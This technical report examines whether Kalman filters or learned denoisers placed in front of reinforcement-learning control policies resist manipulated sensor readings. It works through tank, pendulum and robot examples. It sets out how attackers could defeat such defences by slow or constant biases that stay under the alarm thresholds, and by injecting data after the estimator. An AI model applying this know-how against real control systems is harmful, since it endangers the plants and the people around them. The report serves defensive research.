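# State estimators between sensors and learned control policies as a defence against manipulated readings

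## The control loop, the estimator and the attacker

State estimation infers the condition of a physical system from measurements that are noisy, incomplete or both. Rudolf Kálmán published the best-known method, the Kalman filter, in 1960, and engineers soon built it into the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computer to protect against random error. Neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning can now control tanks, motors and parts of power grids, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the sensor readings can make them take bad actions. A more recent proposal is to put an estimator between the sensors and the neural network. It might absorb some of those changes, because a physical process cannot move in arbitrary ways and a model of it can roughly predict the next reading. It is much less clear whether this still works against an attacker who knows about the estimator, and how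 much the estimator worsens control in ordinary operation.

### Once round the loop

*Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides a feedback control system into four parts. The plant is the physical process under control. Sensors measure it, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and actuators such as valves and pumps carry out the commands. The sensors then measure the changed plant, and the loop repeats. In this report, the controller is a policy, a trained neural network that maps its input to a control action. The defence inserts an estimator between the sensors and the policy.

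The state, the reading and the estimate are different quantities. A tank's state is its true water level, say 50.0 cm, which nobody can observe directly. The level sensor might give a reading of 51.3 cm, and the estimator might then produce an estimate of 50.4 cm. More generally, the state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant will behave. A motor's state includes the speed as well as the angle of its shaft, even if only the angle has a sensor. Estimators are usually used because some of these quantities have no sensor. Urbina and colleagues show the estimate feeding the control logic, the prediction of the next reading, and checks that the plant is still within safe limits.

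McAllister and Rasmussen (2016), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs*, built this arrangement into a learning system for a standard test problem, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. Their policy receives the filter's best guess of the state instead of the raw reading. Balancing the pole requires a policy whose command changes steeply with the pole's angle, so that the cart can get under it in time. The same steepness turns sensor noise into large swings of the command, which quickly destabilise the system. The noise here is random, but a steep policy amplifies an error chosen by an attacker just as readily.

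### Why a small change in the input can matter

A reinforcement-learning policy starts as a network with more or less arbitrary weights. It issues an action, the plant or a simulation of it responds, and a reward function written by the designer scores the result. For a tank, the score might be the negative of the squared distance between the level and a 50 cm target. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as the expected sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. That sum does not directly reward a gentle response to small changes in the input, and the designer learns little from training about how the policy responds to inputs it never encountered.

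An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how the action responds to each input, then push every input a little in whichever direction moves the action the wrong way, so that the small effects add up. If a policy has 50 inputs and its action changes by 0.1 for each unit of change in any one of them, pushing all 50 by 0.1 in the worst directions moves the action by 0.5. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.07. Wu and colleagues likewise describe the sensitivity of neural networks as most pronounced when the input has many dimensions, and attribute it to a strong dependence on local gradients (the slopes in this example) and to amplification by the network's nonlinear layers. A policy with a single level sensor doesn't have many inputs whose effects can add up, but its action can still change sharply with that one reading.

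### The Kalman filter in two steps

The filter needs a model of the plant and of the sensors:

x(t+1) = F x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action and y(t) is the reading. F describes how the state carries over to the next step by itself, B how the action changes it, and H which parts of the state the sensors measure. The process noise w(t), with variance Q, represents anything that moves the plant but is missing from the model, such as a small leak. The sensor noise v(t) has variance R. Both noises have an average of zero. If the state or the reading contains several numbers, F, B, H, Q and R are matrices.

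The first step predicts. It moves the old estimate x̂(t) forward with the model, and it moves forward P(t), the variance of the error in that estimate:

x̂⁻(t+1) = F x̂(t) + B u(t)

P⁻(t+1) = F P(t) Fᵀ + Q

The minus sign marks a value from before the new reading arrives, and ᵀ is the matrix transpose, which does nothing to a single number. The second step corrects the prediction with the reading:

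r(t+1) = y(t+1) − H x̂⁻(t+1)

K(t+1) = P⁻(t+1) Hᵀ [H P⁻(t+1) Hᵀ + R]⁻¹

x̂(t+1) = x̂⁻(t+1) + K(t+1) r(t+1)

P(t+1) = [I − K(t+1) H] P⁻(t+1)

The quantity r is the innovation, the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction of it. K is the gain, which sets how much of the innovation the filter adds to its estimate. I is the identity matrix, or 1 when the state is a single number.

*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) gives a short route to these formulas. It treats the prediction and the reading as two noisy measurements of the same state and combines them by least squares, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For one directly measured quantity, this means finding the value ξ that minimises (ξ − x̂⁻)²/P⁻ + (y − ξ)²/R. Setting the derivative to zero gives x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(y − x̂⁻), with K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R). The gain K is therefore larger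 when the prediction is more uncertain or the sensor is less noisy.

The derivation of the Kalman filter assumes that the noise has zero mean and known variance. Under those assumptions, the filter gives the linear unbiased estimate with the smallest error variance, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. If the noise is also Gaussian, no nonlinear estimator has a lower mean squared error. An attacker's additions to a reading need not have zero mean or known variance, so the filter's optimality does not by itself show that it resists attack.

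Chiani and colleagues also give an example in which a position reading changes the estimate of speed. A robot moves along a line at about 4 m/s, and a sensor reports its position every half second but not its speed. At the second step, the position reading is 0.532 m ahead of the prediction. The filter multiplies this difference by a gain of 1.375 to correct its speed estimate, which rises from 3.92 to 4.66 m/s. An attacker who falsified only that position reading by 0.1 m would therefore have changed the speed estimate by about 0.14 m/s.

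Any estimator that runs a plant model and corrects it with the readings is an observer, regardless of how the designer chooses K. A denoiser is a neural network that uses no plant model and instead learns from examples what normal data look like. It takes a corrupted reading, or a sequence of them, and outputs a reconstruction of the clean reading or the state.

### The tank

A tank with one level sensor is enough to make most of the later points concrete. Its level x, in centimetres, follows

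x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u(t) is the water that the policy adds or removes during the step, expressed as a change of level. The sensor reports y(t) = x(t) + v(t). The process noise has variance Q = 0.05 and the sensor noise has variance R = 1, so a raw reading is typically off by about 1 cm. In the terms of the general model, F, B and H all equal 1.

With these constants the gain settles down. If the filter starts with an error variance of 1, its gain over the first five steps is 0.51, 0.36, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23, and the limit follows from a little algebra. Once P⁻ has stopped changing, prediction must add back exactly the uncertainty that correction removes:

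P⁻ = P⁻R/(P⁻ + R) + Q

Multiplying out gives (P⁻)² − QP⁻ − QR = 0, or (P⁻)² − 0.05P⁻ − 0.05 = 0. The positive solution is P⁻ = (0.05 + 0.45)/2 = 0.25, and hence

K = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2

The error variance after correction is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the typical error is about 0.45 cm. That is less than half the typical error of the raw reading, if the model and the two variances are right.

Suppose the estimate is 50.0 cm and the policy adds 1 cm of water. The filter predicts 51.0 cm. If the sensor reports 53.0 cm, the innovation is 2.0 cm and the new estimate is 51.4 cm. The calculation is the same whether those 2 cm came from noise, an unexpected inflow or an attacker. A false offset in one reading moves the estimate by a fifth of the offset, and the resulting error then shrinks by a fifth with each unmanipulated reading. If the attacker keeps up the offset, the error accumulates.

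The gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. Raising Q to 1 increases the gain to about 0.62, so the estimate follows the sensor closely, whether or not the sensor is right. Chiani and colleagues note that engineers usually tune both variances by trial, and that too small a Q can make the filter slow to converge, while too large a Q makes it jumpy. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* that a gain of zero would remove the attacker's influence entirely, but would also prevent the observer from using its measurements.

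The gain does not depend on the readings, so an attacker cannot change it by feeding in odd data. For the same reason, as *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (2025) observes, an engineer can calculate the steady gain in advance if the matrices are constant, and write it into the code. An attacker who knows Q and R can calculate it too.

### The alarm on the innovation

The innovation also serves as a warning. If an intake valve opens and the reported level does not rise, the valve or the sensor is faulty or has been tampered with. In normal operation the tank's innovation has variance P⁻ + R = 1.25. The commonly used chi-squared test squares the innovation, divides by that variance and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives 1% as the usual false-alarm rate. For the tank with Gaussian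 noise, the alarm is then raised whenever the innovation exceeds about 2.9 cm in either direction, which produces one false alarm per hundred steps on average.

That test uses only the current innovation, so an attacker who holds the innovation at 2 cm for an hour never sets it off. Urbina and colleagues compare such stateless tests with stateful ones, which keep a running score of past deviations. One stateful test, CUSUM, adds the size of each innovation to the score, subtracts a fixed allowance δ and resets the score to zero if it goes negative. In normal operation the size of the tank's innovation averages about 0.9 cm, so with δ = 1 the score stays low. Under a constant 2 cm innovation it rises by 1 at every step until it crosses the threshold. In Urbina and colleagues' experiments the stateful tests did better than the stateless ones, but a stealthy attack can still evade them by keeping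 the innovation small enough that the score stays below the threshold.

The plant also needs a plan for what to do after an alarm. One design in their survey, for a chemical reactor, ignores the sensors and runs on predictions alone. In the tank, that would add 0.05 to the error variance at each step. After 16 steps the prediction would be as uncertain as a single raw reading, so this fallback is only a temporary measure.

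### What the attacker can change

The relevant attack is an observation perturbation, which changes a sensor reading without directly changing the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the standard definition in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, as part of a formal decision problem. When the plant is in state s, the policy chooses its action from the perturbed reading ν(s), but the plant's next state depends on that action and the true state s. Any physical damage therefore comes from the policy's own actions. For example, a car that steers by a falsified position can drive into a wall that its planner places somewhere else.

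Without a limit, the attacker could report anything, so Zhang and colleagues restrict ν(s) to a set of allowed values near s. In the simplest case, the set is defined by a budget ε, the most the attacker can change a reading at each step. With a budget of 2 cm, the attacker can report any level within 2 cm of what the sensor would have shown.

With an estimator in the loop, it matters whether the analyst measures this budget at the sensor or at the policy's input. Zhang and colleagues define the perturbation as a change to the policy's input. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) instead applies it to the sensor measurements, before they reach the estimator. In the tank example, a 2 cm change at the sensor becomes a 0.4 cm change at the policy's input on the first step. A fair comparison of policies with and without an estimator therefore has to use the same ε at the sensor.

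A threat model also has to list the sensors the attacker can alter. If the attacker alters one of several, readings from the others keep moving the estimate back toward the true state. If the attacker alters every sensor, as Stafström and colleagues assume, the estimator can check the readings only against the plant model.

The defence also depends on where the attacker enters the loop. A change at the sensor, or on the link from the sensor to the estimator, passes through the correction step and is checked by the alarm. A change made after the estimator bypasses both. Someone who can overwrite the estimate on its way to the policy can feed the policy any level they like, and neither the gain nor the innovation affects it. Altering the command on its way to the actuator also bypasses the defence, although later readings may reveal the change. Even a good estimator protects very little if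 it runs on the same compromised computer as the policy.

Some systems split the estimator in two, so an attack can occur between the two parts instead of before or after the whole estimator. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) describes a layout in which a filter at the sensor computes the innovation from true measurements and sends it over a network to a remote estimator, which updates its estimate with whatever innovation arrives. The attacker alters the innovation in transit. The filter at the sensor keeps comparing the readings with its own, correct estimate, so its later innovations do not correct the remote estimate. In the ordinary tank, a single false innovation of 2 cm causes an error of 0.4 cm that fades over the following steps, but in the split layout that error would persist. The paper assumes that the remote estimate does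 not feed back into the plant, as in a monitoring system, so its results do not carry over directly to a policy that acts on the estimate.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks on learned policies often assume full knowledge of the network, as do the "white-box" attacks in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. An attacker who knows the policy may still not know the estimator. An unaware attacker optimises the perturbation against the policy alone, as if the readings went straight into it, and the estimator then distorts the perturbed readings. An adaptive attacker optimises against the policy and the estimator together. Stopping an unaware attacker is weak evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive one, because the attack may have failed only by omitting a correction for the estimator that would have been easy to make.

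The knowledge needed for an adaptive attack is not especially hard to get. Stafström and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the observer's current estimate, and justify this with an earlier result that an attacker with the plant model and access to the readings can work the estimate out. In the tank example, an attacker who also overhears the commands can do this by running their own copy of the filter on the same readings. Whatever the copy's initial error, the gap between the two estimates shrinks by a fifth at each step, so a copy that starts 10 cm off is within about 0.1 cm after 20 steps.

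Other work assumes that the attacker knows far less. The attacker in *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* listens to normal readings for a while and then injects false signals on the link to the estimator, without knowing the plant matrices or the noise variances. In *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026), the attacker also doesn't know the gain, the remote estimator's state, or the detector and its threshold. Both attackers target the estimate itself, and neither setting includes a learned policy. Neither label fits these attackers neatly, because they know that an estimator exists and target it but cannot optimise against its exact settings.

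## The case for a model-based filter in front of the policy

An attacker can report any level within the budget, but the pump and drain limit how far the real level can move in one step. Suppose the pump can add at most 1 cm per step, and a reading comes in 5 cm above the last one. Either the reading is wrong or something has happened that the model leaves out, such as a burst inlet pipe. A policy that receives only the current reading can't detect the jump, because it has no record of the previous reading, and it reacts to the full 5 cm. The tank's Kalman filter corrects its predicted level by only a fifth of the difference between the reading and that prediction.

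This example generalises because the plant's dynamics tie each reading to the ones before it, and usually tie the sensors to one another. Most changes an attacker could make therefore produce readings inconsistent with how the plant behaves, and the filter largely discounts them. Some perturbations do fit the model and get through, but they reach the policy as a plausible state close to the true one. Training covers plausible states, but not the odd combinations of inputs that an attacker computes from the network's weights.

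How much the filter discounts a perturbation depends on how the perturbation varies over time. For a plant with one sensor, a few lines of algebra give the size of this discount.

### How a false reading reaches the estimate

When the state is a single number, the model's F is also a single number, a, and the plant moves from x(t−1) to a·x(t−1) + u(t−1). For the tank, a = 1. We ignore noise for now and suppose that the attacker adds δ(t) to the reading at step t.

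Define the error as the estimate minus the true state. The filter predicts a·x̂(t−1) + u(t−1), so its prediction is off by a·error(t−1). The reading is off by δ(t). The innovation is therefore off by δ(t) − a·error(t−1), and K times that enters the estimate:

error(t) = a(1−K)·error(t−1) + K·δ(t)

The action u cancels because it moves the plant and the prediction by the same amount. However badly the policy behaves, its actions don't make the estimate worse, as long as the model is right and the actuators do what the filter assumes. Noise adds its own error, but because the equation is linear, it doesn't change the error the attacker causes.

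Applying the equation repeatedly, with φ = a(1−K), gives the error as a weighted sum of everything the attacker has added so far:

error(t) = K·[δ(t) + φ·δ(t−1) + φ²·δ(t−2) + …]

For the tank, K = 0.2 and φ = 0.8. As before, a single false reading of 1 cm causes an error of 0.2 cm that then fades. If the perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 cm, successive terms mostly cancel, and the error settles into alternating between plus and minus K/(1+φ) = 0.2/1.8 = 0.11 cm. If the attacker adds 1 cm to every reading, the terms accumulate to K/(1−φ) = 0.2/0.2 = 1 cm, so the estimate is eventually wrong by the full bias.

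White noise, meaning independent random errors at each step, falls between these cases. The variances add, so the variance of the resulting error is K²/(1−φ²) = 0.04/0.36 = 0.11 times that of the noise, and its standard deviation is a third of the noise's. This agrees with the error variance of 0.2 found earlier for the tank, to which sensor noise contributes 0.11 and process noise the other 0.09.

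The filter weakens slow perturbations less than fast ones. A perturbation that rises and falls once every four steps reaches the estimate at 0.16 of its original size. The fraction rises to 0.34 for a ten-step cycle, 0.58 for twenty steps and 0.91 for sixty. The filter also delays real changes that the model did not predict, which is a drawback in ordinary operation.

Suppose a simple policy adds half the gap between 50 cm and the water level it receives. If the attacker alternates the offset between +2 and −2 cm, the true level swings by 0.67 cm either side of 50 cm when the policy works on raw readings, and by 0.07 cm when it works behind the filter. If the attacker holds the offset at +2 cm, the true level settles at 48 cm in both cases, but takes longer to get there with the filter.

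### Stable and unstable plants

The result for a constant bias depends on the plant. In the table, K is fixed at 0.2 and a varies. Each entry is the size of the estimation error caused by a sensor perturbation of size 1.

| Perturbation | a = 0.9 | a = 1 (tank) | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false reading, at its peak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Alternating in sign | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| White noise (standard deviation) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
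| Constant bias | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

With a = 0.9, the plant loses a tenth of any deviation at each step, just as a warm room cools toward the outside temperature. A room can stay 1 degree too warm only with extra heat, which the model does not include. The prediction therefore pulls the estimate back toward the true value at each step, so the estimate shifts by less than the full bias.

The tank has no such pull. Water stays at 52 cm as readily as at 50 cm, so the filter can't use the model to distinguish a run of readings 2 cm too high from accurate readings of a fuller tank. Changing the gain K doesn't help, because with a = 1 the expression K/(1 − a(1−K)) equals 1 for any K above zero. The gain only affects how quickly the full bias reaches the estimate.

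The last column describes a plant that moves away from its resting point once disturbed, such as a pole balanced on its end. The model multiplies any error in the estimate by 1.05 before the next reading arrives. A constant bias of 1 in the readings raises the error until it settles at 1.25, where the correction from each reading offsets that growth. The filter therefore makes the attack worse, since the error would be 1 on raw readings.

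Part of this comes from holding K fixed, since the optimal gain also depends on a. If the engineer recalculates K with the tank's noise variances, the constant-bias figures become 0.62 for the stable plant and 1.19 for the unstable one. For any a above 1 and any K below 1, the figure stays above 1 as long as the filter is stable. This is a problem for the defence because balancing problems need steep policies, and those are the policies for which McAllister and Rasmussen found filtering so useful against random noise.

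### What an attacker would choose

When a is positive and K is below 1, all the weights in the sum (K, Kφ, Kφ² and so on) are positive. An attacker who can change each reading by at most ε therefore causes the largest error with a constant bias, shifting every reading by the full ε in the same direction. In the tank, this bias produces 67% of its final error after five steps and 89% after ten.

The filter's protection therefore depends heavily on the type of perturbation. It cuts an alternating perturbation to a ninth, so an attacker would need to make the perturbation nine times as large to cause the same error. An attacker who optimises through the filter will instead switch to a constant or slowly changing offset, which in the tank causes as much error as it would without the filter. A slow enough drift also hardly disturbs the innovation, so the alarm may miss it.

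A filter may or may not be effective against an attack designed without it in mind. Many attacks on learned policies use the perturbation that changes the current action the most. Pushing the reading up or down can change the action by similar amounts, so the perturbation's sign may flip from step to step, in which case the filter removes most of the effect. But an attacker who wants to drain the tank would report the highest permitted level at every step, even without knowing about the filter. The filter is less effective against this attack because the perturbation changes slowly. An evaluation that used only attacks with flipping signs would make the filter look much better than it is.

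Some plants have a resonance, a frequency at which small pushes build up into large movements. An attacker might do more harm to such a plant with an oscillating error in the estimate than with a larger constant one. The filter can offer lasting protection against this if the resonance is fast compared with the filter's response. With the tank's gain, an attacker who had to push once every four steps would get only 16% of the budget into the estimate, even if they knew about the filter.

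### Several sensors tied by one model

A filter with one sensor can compare a reading only with past data. The case for a plant model is strongest when there are several sensors, because the filter can then also compare readings from the same time step.

The policy with 50 inputs might be reading 50 thermometers in one well-stirred tank. The attacker moves each reading by 0.1 degrees in whichever direction affects the action more. Because the tank has only one temperature, a filter that models it can average the readings into one estimate if they are equally noisy. The policy receives only this estimate, so the pattern of changes that exploited the network's weights never reaches it. If half the readings move up and half move down, the average doesn't change. The attacker can still move every reading up, but the estimate then rises by at most 0.1 degrees, and the policy reacts as it would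 if the water really were that much warmer.

Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, describe the same idea geometrically. When there are more measurements than state variables, uncorrupted measurements lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space of possible readings, and an observer can move a corrupted set back toward that surface. Their example is a pendulum whose sensors report the sine and cosine of one angle, so the squares of the two readings must add up to 1. At 30 degrees the readings are 0.5 and 0.87. If an attacker raises the sine reading to 0.6, the squares add up to 1.11, which no angle can produce. The nearest point that fits corresponds to 34.7 degrees, whereas the sine alone would give 36.9.

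That check is weak near the upright position, where a balancing pendulum spends its time. The cosine hardly changes with the angle there, so it gives little information about an error in the sine. In Gupta and Yang's simulation, the attacker could shift the sine by about 0.016. For an upright pendulum, that shift raises the sum of the squares from 1 to only 1.00025, and moving the pair back onto the unit circle removes practically none of the error.

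Even where the link is strong, the filter may reduce the effect of a false reading without removing it. If the water tank has a second, identical level sensor, the optimal gain is 0.27 in total, or about 0.135 for each sensor, and a constant 2 cm bias in one of them moves the estimate by 1 cm instead of 2 cm. If one sensor has a noise variance of 0.25 and the other a variance of 1, the filter gives 80% of the weight to the more precise one, so an attacker would start with that one. A second sensor also makes a constant bias easier to detect. With only one sensor, the innovation caused by the bias fades as the estimate follows the readings, but two sensors keep differing by 2 cm, and averaging the difference over 50 steps reduces its random part to about 0.2 cm. A check on that difference would easily expose the attack, although the difference alone doesn't show which sensor is at fault.

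One can judge a sensor arrangement by whether the sensors outside the attacker's control, together with the model, still determine the state. A flow meter on the tank's inlet doesn't determine the level, because it shows how much the level changes but not where it started, so it can't correct a lasting offset in the level sensor. An uncompromised sensor of a pendulum's angular velocity can reveal a false angle reading, even though it doesn't measure the angle. A leaning pendulum accelerates under gravity, so if the angle sensor reports a lean but the angular velocity doesn't show the expected acceleration, the reported angle is inconsistent with the model. But an attacker who compromises a network link may control all the sensors that share it, even if they measure different physical quantities.

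*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tested how much of this protection a Kalman filter provides. The paper simulated a pole on a cart with three sensors. A wheel encoder measured the cart's position and velocity, a camera measured the cart's position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measured the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity. An extended Kalman filter, the usual version for nonlinear systems, combined their readings. The attacks added constant biases, for example 0.5 to both of the encoder's readings.

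Three of the defences were variants of the Kalman filter that reduce the gain when a reading looks like an outlier, and Andersson and Dán tuned them separately for each attack. Another replaced all sensor readings with predictions after an alarm, and had the unrealistic advantage of a signal when the attack ended. Some of the baseline methods kept the pole up when the encoder attack lasted half a second, but every baseline method dropped it in all 50 simulations of each longer attack.

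Andersson and Dán attribute this to drift. Once a filter stops using its readings, it relies on its own predictions, which quickly become inaccurate on an unstable plant. In the example with a = 1.05, an uncorrected error doubles about every 14 steps. The cart-pole simulation uses 5-millisecond steps, so half a second is 100 steps.

The paper's own method failed much less often. It continually updates the probability that each sensor is under attack, based on which parts of the state have triggered alarms and which sensors feed those parts. It then switches off the suspect sensors and re-runs the filter over recent data without them, which also removes the error they had already caused. When a sensor's status is uncertain, one version briefly issues a command chosen to maximize the difference between the predictions made with and without that sensor. The method still needs uncompromised sensors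 to fall back on. In the hardest scenario, the attacker compromised all three sensors, but one after another.

The experiment supports using a model that connects several sensors, but it gives little support for the plain filter. The model helped when the defence used it to find and remove the bad sensor. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical design calculated from the plant model, so the results don't show how a learned policy would have coped with the remaining errors.

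### The towing-tank experiment

*Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares a learned policy with and without a Kalman filter on real hardware. The researchers towed a cylinder about 5 cm wide through 8 metres of water at 0.2 m/s, with two much thinner cylinders just behind it. The policy had to learn that spinning the thin cylinders fast enough in opposite directions narrows the wake and so reduces the drag.

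Ten times a second, the policy received the drag and lift coefficients (the measured forces scaled by the speed and size of the cylinders) and set the speeds of the two thin cylinders. Each run lasted 40 seconds, and the thin cylinders stayed still for the first four, so the policy made about 360 decisions per run. The training algorithm updated the policy between runs.

With a Kalman filter on the force measurements, the drag fell close to its known minimum within about 10 runs, or half an hour. Without the filter, the policy was still doing worse than this after 200 runs. It had not learned to drive the second thin cylinder, and both drag and lift remained large. *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the same work, reports a drag coefficient of 1.17 with the thin cylinders at rest and 0.72 at the minimum.

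The comparison may not isolate the effect of filtering the policy's input. The reward penalised the square of the drag and, more lightly, the square of the lift. Fan and colleagues write that the reward at each step came from the state and action of the next interaction, and that the filter acted when the policy requested the state. If the reward used the same filtered values, which seems likely but which they do not state, then the filter reduced noise in both the policy's input and the reward used to train it. A noisy reward can ruin training by itself, because the algorithm can't distinguish a better action from a favourable measurement error. If the reward was filtered too, some of the benefit, perhaps most of it, came from better training and would not appear if an engineer added a filter to an already trained policy.

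Fan and colleagues also report few repeats, with two of the filtered experiment and none of the unfiltered one. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, as their third experiment illustrates. It kept the filter but dropped the lift from the reward. The drag coefficient stuck at about 0.83 from the 55th run to the 150th, before random exploration brought it down to the minimum. Someone who had stopped at run 150 would have called the experiment a failure. The unfiltered policy might likewise have improved at run 250, or on a second attempt.

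A detailed simulation of the flow gives some support to the view that measurement noise was the obstacle. In the simulation, the same learning algorithm with the same reward and no Kalman filter did learn to spin both thin cylinders near full speed, and the drag coefficient fell from about 1.0 to 0.7. The simulated runs were much shorter, with 10 decisions each, so this is not a perfect control.

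Most importantly for the defence, the towing-tank experiment did not include an attack. The filter removed high-frequency oscillations from the drag signal, which the tank calculation suggests it should do well. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have stopped a constant false offset in the force sensor.

### No direct test under attack

A direct test would fix the weights of one trained policy and apply the same adversarial perturbations to its sensor readings twice, once with the policy receiving the readings directly and once with a Kalman filter in between. Searches of the general literature and of work on drone control found no such test. Work on power grids, road vehicles and process plants has been searched less thoroughly, so one may exist there.

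Existing experiments each lack a learned policy, a model-based filter or an attacker. Fan and colleagues tested a learned policy with a Kalman filter but no attacker, while Andersson and Dán included Kalman filters and an attacker but no learned policy. In power systems, *Cubature Kalman Filter as a Robust State Estimator Against Model Uncertainty* (2025) analyses the accuracy of a Kalman-type estimator under random, replayed and falsified readings. Researchers who have attacked a learned policy with an estimator in front of it have tended to use a learned estimator, as did Gupta and Yang, and Xiong, Eappen and colleagues in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022).

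The closest experiment to the raw-readings half of the test used a simulated drone. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a quadcopter by acting directly on its reported position, velocity and orientation. The quadcopter crashed every time under a GPS attack that made the reported position drift away from the true one, and every time under an attack that made the gyroscope's readings oscillate. Their defence, a learned encoder, prevented crashes under both attacks, but they did not try a Kalman filter.

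An attack that makes a drone's gyroscope readings oscillate and one that makes its GPS position drift would together be a good test of the argument for a model-based filter. A Kalman filter should remove much of the oscillation if it is fast compared with the filter's response. GPS drift is slow, and the drone's accelerometer and optical-flow sensor measure changes in motion or position, not absolute position. Unless another sensor measures absolute position, most of the drift should reach the policy.

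## The case for a learned denoiser in front of the policy

A Kalman filter needs the matrices F, B and H, and for many plants nobody can write them down accurately. The dynamics of a walking robot change every time a foot touches or leaves the ground, and its policy may receive hundreds of readings whose relations no engineer has worked out. Its operators may still have millions of readings from normal operation. A denoiser can learn from these recordings which readings normally occur together or follow one another, and then estimate what the readings would have been without an attack.

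An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. For the pendulum whose sensors report the sine and cosine of its angle, an autoencoder whose middle layer holds only one number can reproduce both readings well only if that number encodes the angle. Its output then stays close to the unit circle even when an attacker has moved the input off it, and the designer doesn't have to specify that the squares of the two readings add up to 1.

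A denoiser also leaves the trained policy unchanged, so an engineer can put one in front of a policy that would be expensive to retrain. If the denoiser rarely intervenes, it reduces reward only slightly in normal operation. Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the policy itself and usually exposes it to attacks while it is running, which would make a real robot fall often.

### Detecting an attack before correcting it

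In 2022, Xiong and colleagues built a defence from two networks. A detector checks whether the current readings look normal, and a denoiser supplies replacements if they do not.

Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, so its output depends on earlier readings as well as the current ones. In a variational autoencoder the middle layer is random. The encoder turns the readings o into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, the network draws a code z from that distribution, and the decoder turns z back into a set of readings. Training the detector maximises

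log p(o | z) − KL( q(z | o) ‖ p(z) )

averaged over the draws of z. The log-likelihood log p(o | z) is high when the decoder reproduces the readings accurately. The KL term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution q lies from a reference distribution p(z), and keeps the codes from spreading out arbitrarily.

The detector learns only from normal runs, so it should reproduce normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when any single reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold C, and the policy then receives the denoiser's output instead of the raw readings. This test resembles the alarm on the innovation, but a Kalman filter predicts each reading before it arrives, whereas the detector uses the new reading to reconstruct it. A false reading can therefore pull the reconstruction towards itself and shrink the difference.

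The denoiser needs examples of attacked readings paired with the clean originals. To avoid attacking a moving robot, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs and computed attacks on the recordings afterwards. They could do this for two kinds of attack. The opposite attack looks for the permitted perturbation that changes the policy's action the most, which requires only the policy and a recorded reading. The Q-function attack uses a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, and looks for the perturbation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q. The simpler robots needed 10,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, and the more complex ones 20,000.

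This method's weakness is that the recordings come from robots walking normally. A robot under attack starts to stumble, and its true state may then be one that neither network was trained on.

### Rewards with and without the defence

The experiments used five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper with 11 readings to a humanoid with 376. Each robot had one policy trained with TD3, which produces deterministic policies, and one trained with PPO, which produces stochastic ones.

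Two of the four test attacks were new to the denoiser. In the optimal attack, a second network uses reinforcement learning to find the perturbations that reduce the reward most. In the enchanting attack, a planner searches for a harmful sequence of actions and then perturbs the readings so that the policy issues the first action in the sequence. All the attackers attacked only at steps where the expected future reward was low, and none took the defence into account.

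For each policy, the table shows the attack that left the defended robot with the least reward. The last column gives the worst result for a policy trained with ATLA, an adversarial training method, under the same four kinds of attack.

| Robot | Policy | Attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Defence, no attack | ATLA policy, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | Opposite | 390 | 2,219 | 3,506 | 1,761 |
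| Hopper | PPO | Opposite | 271 | 2,615 | 3,201 | 1,761 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | Opposite | 751 | 4,005 | 4,712 | 1,430 |
| Walker2d | PPO | Optimal | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 | 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | Optimal | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,935 | 4,617 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | Optimal | 833 | 3,765 | 7,634 | 4,617 |
| Ant | TD3 | Q-function | −46 | 2,137 | 5,804 | 3,765 |
| Ant | PPO | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 | 3,765 |
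| Humanoid | TD3 | Q-function | 454 | 4,042 | 5,438 | 2,719 |
| Humanoid | PPO | Enchanting | 396 | 1,695 | 4,429 | 2,719 |

The defence raised the reward in every case, but the share of the normal reward it preserved varied widely. Under their worst attacks, the HalfCheetah trained with TD3 kept 91% of its normal reward and the Ant trained with PPO kept only 19%. The Ant's worst attack was the Q-function attack, which the denoiser had trained on, so its low result wasn't due to an unfamiliar attack.

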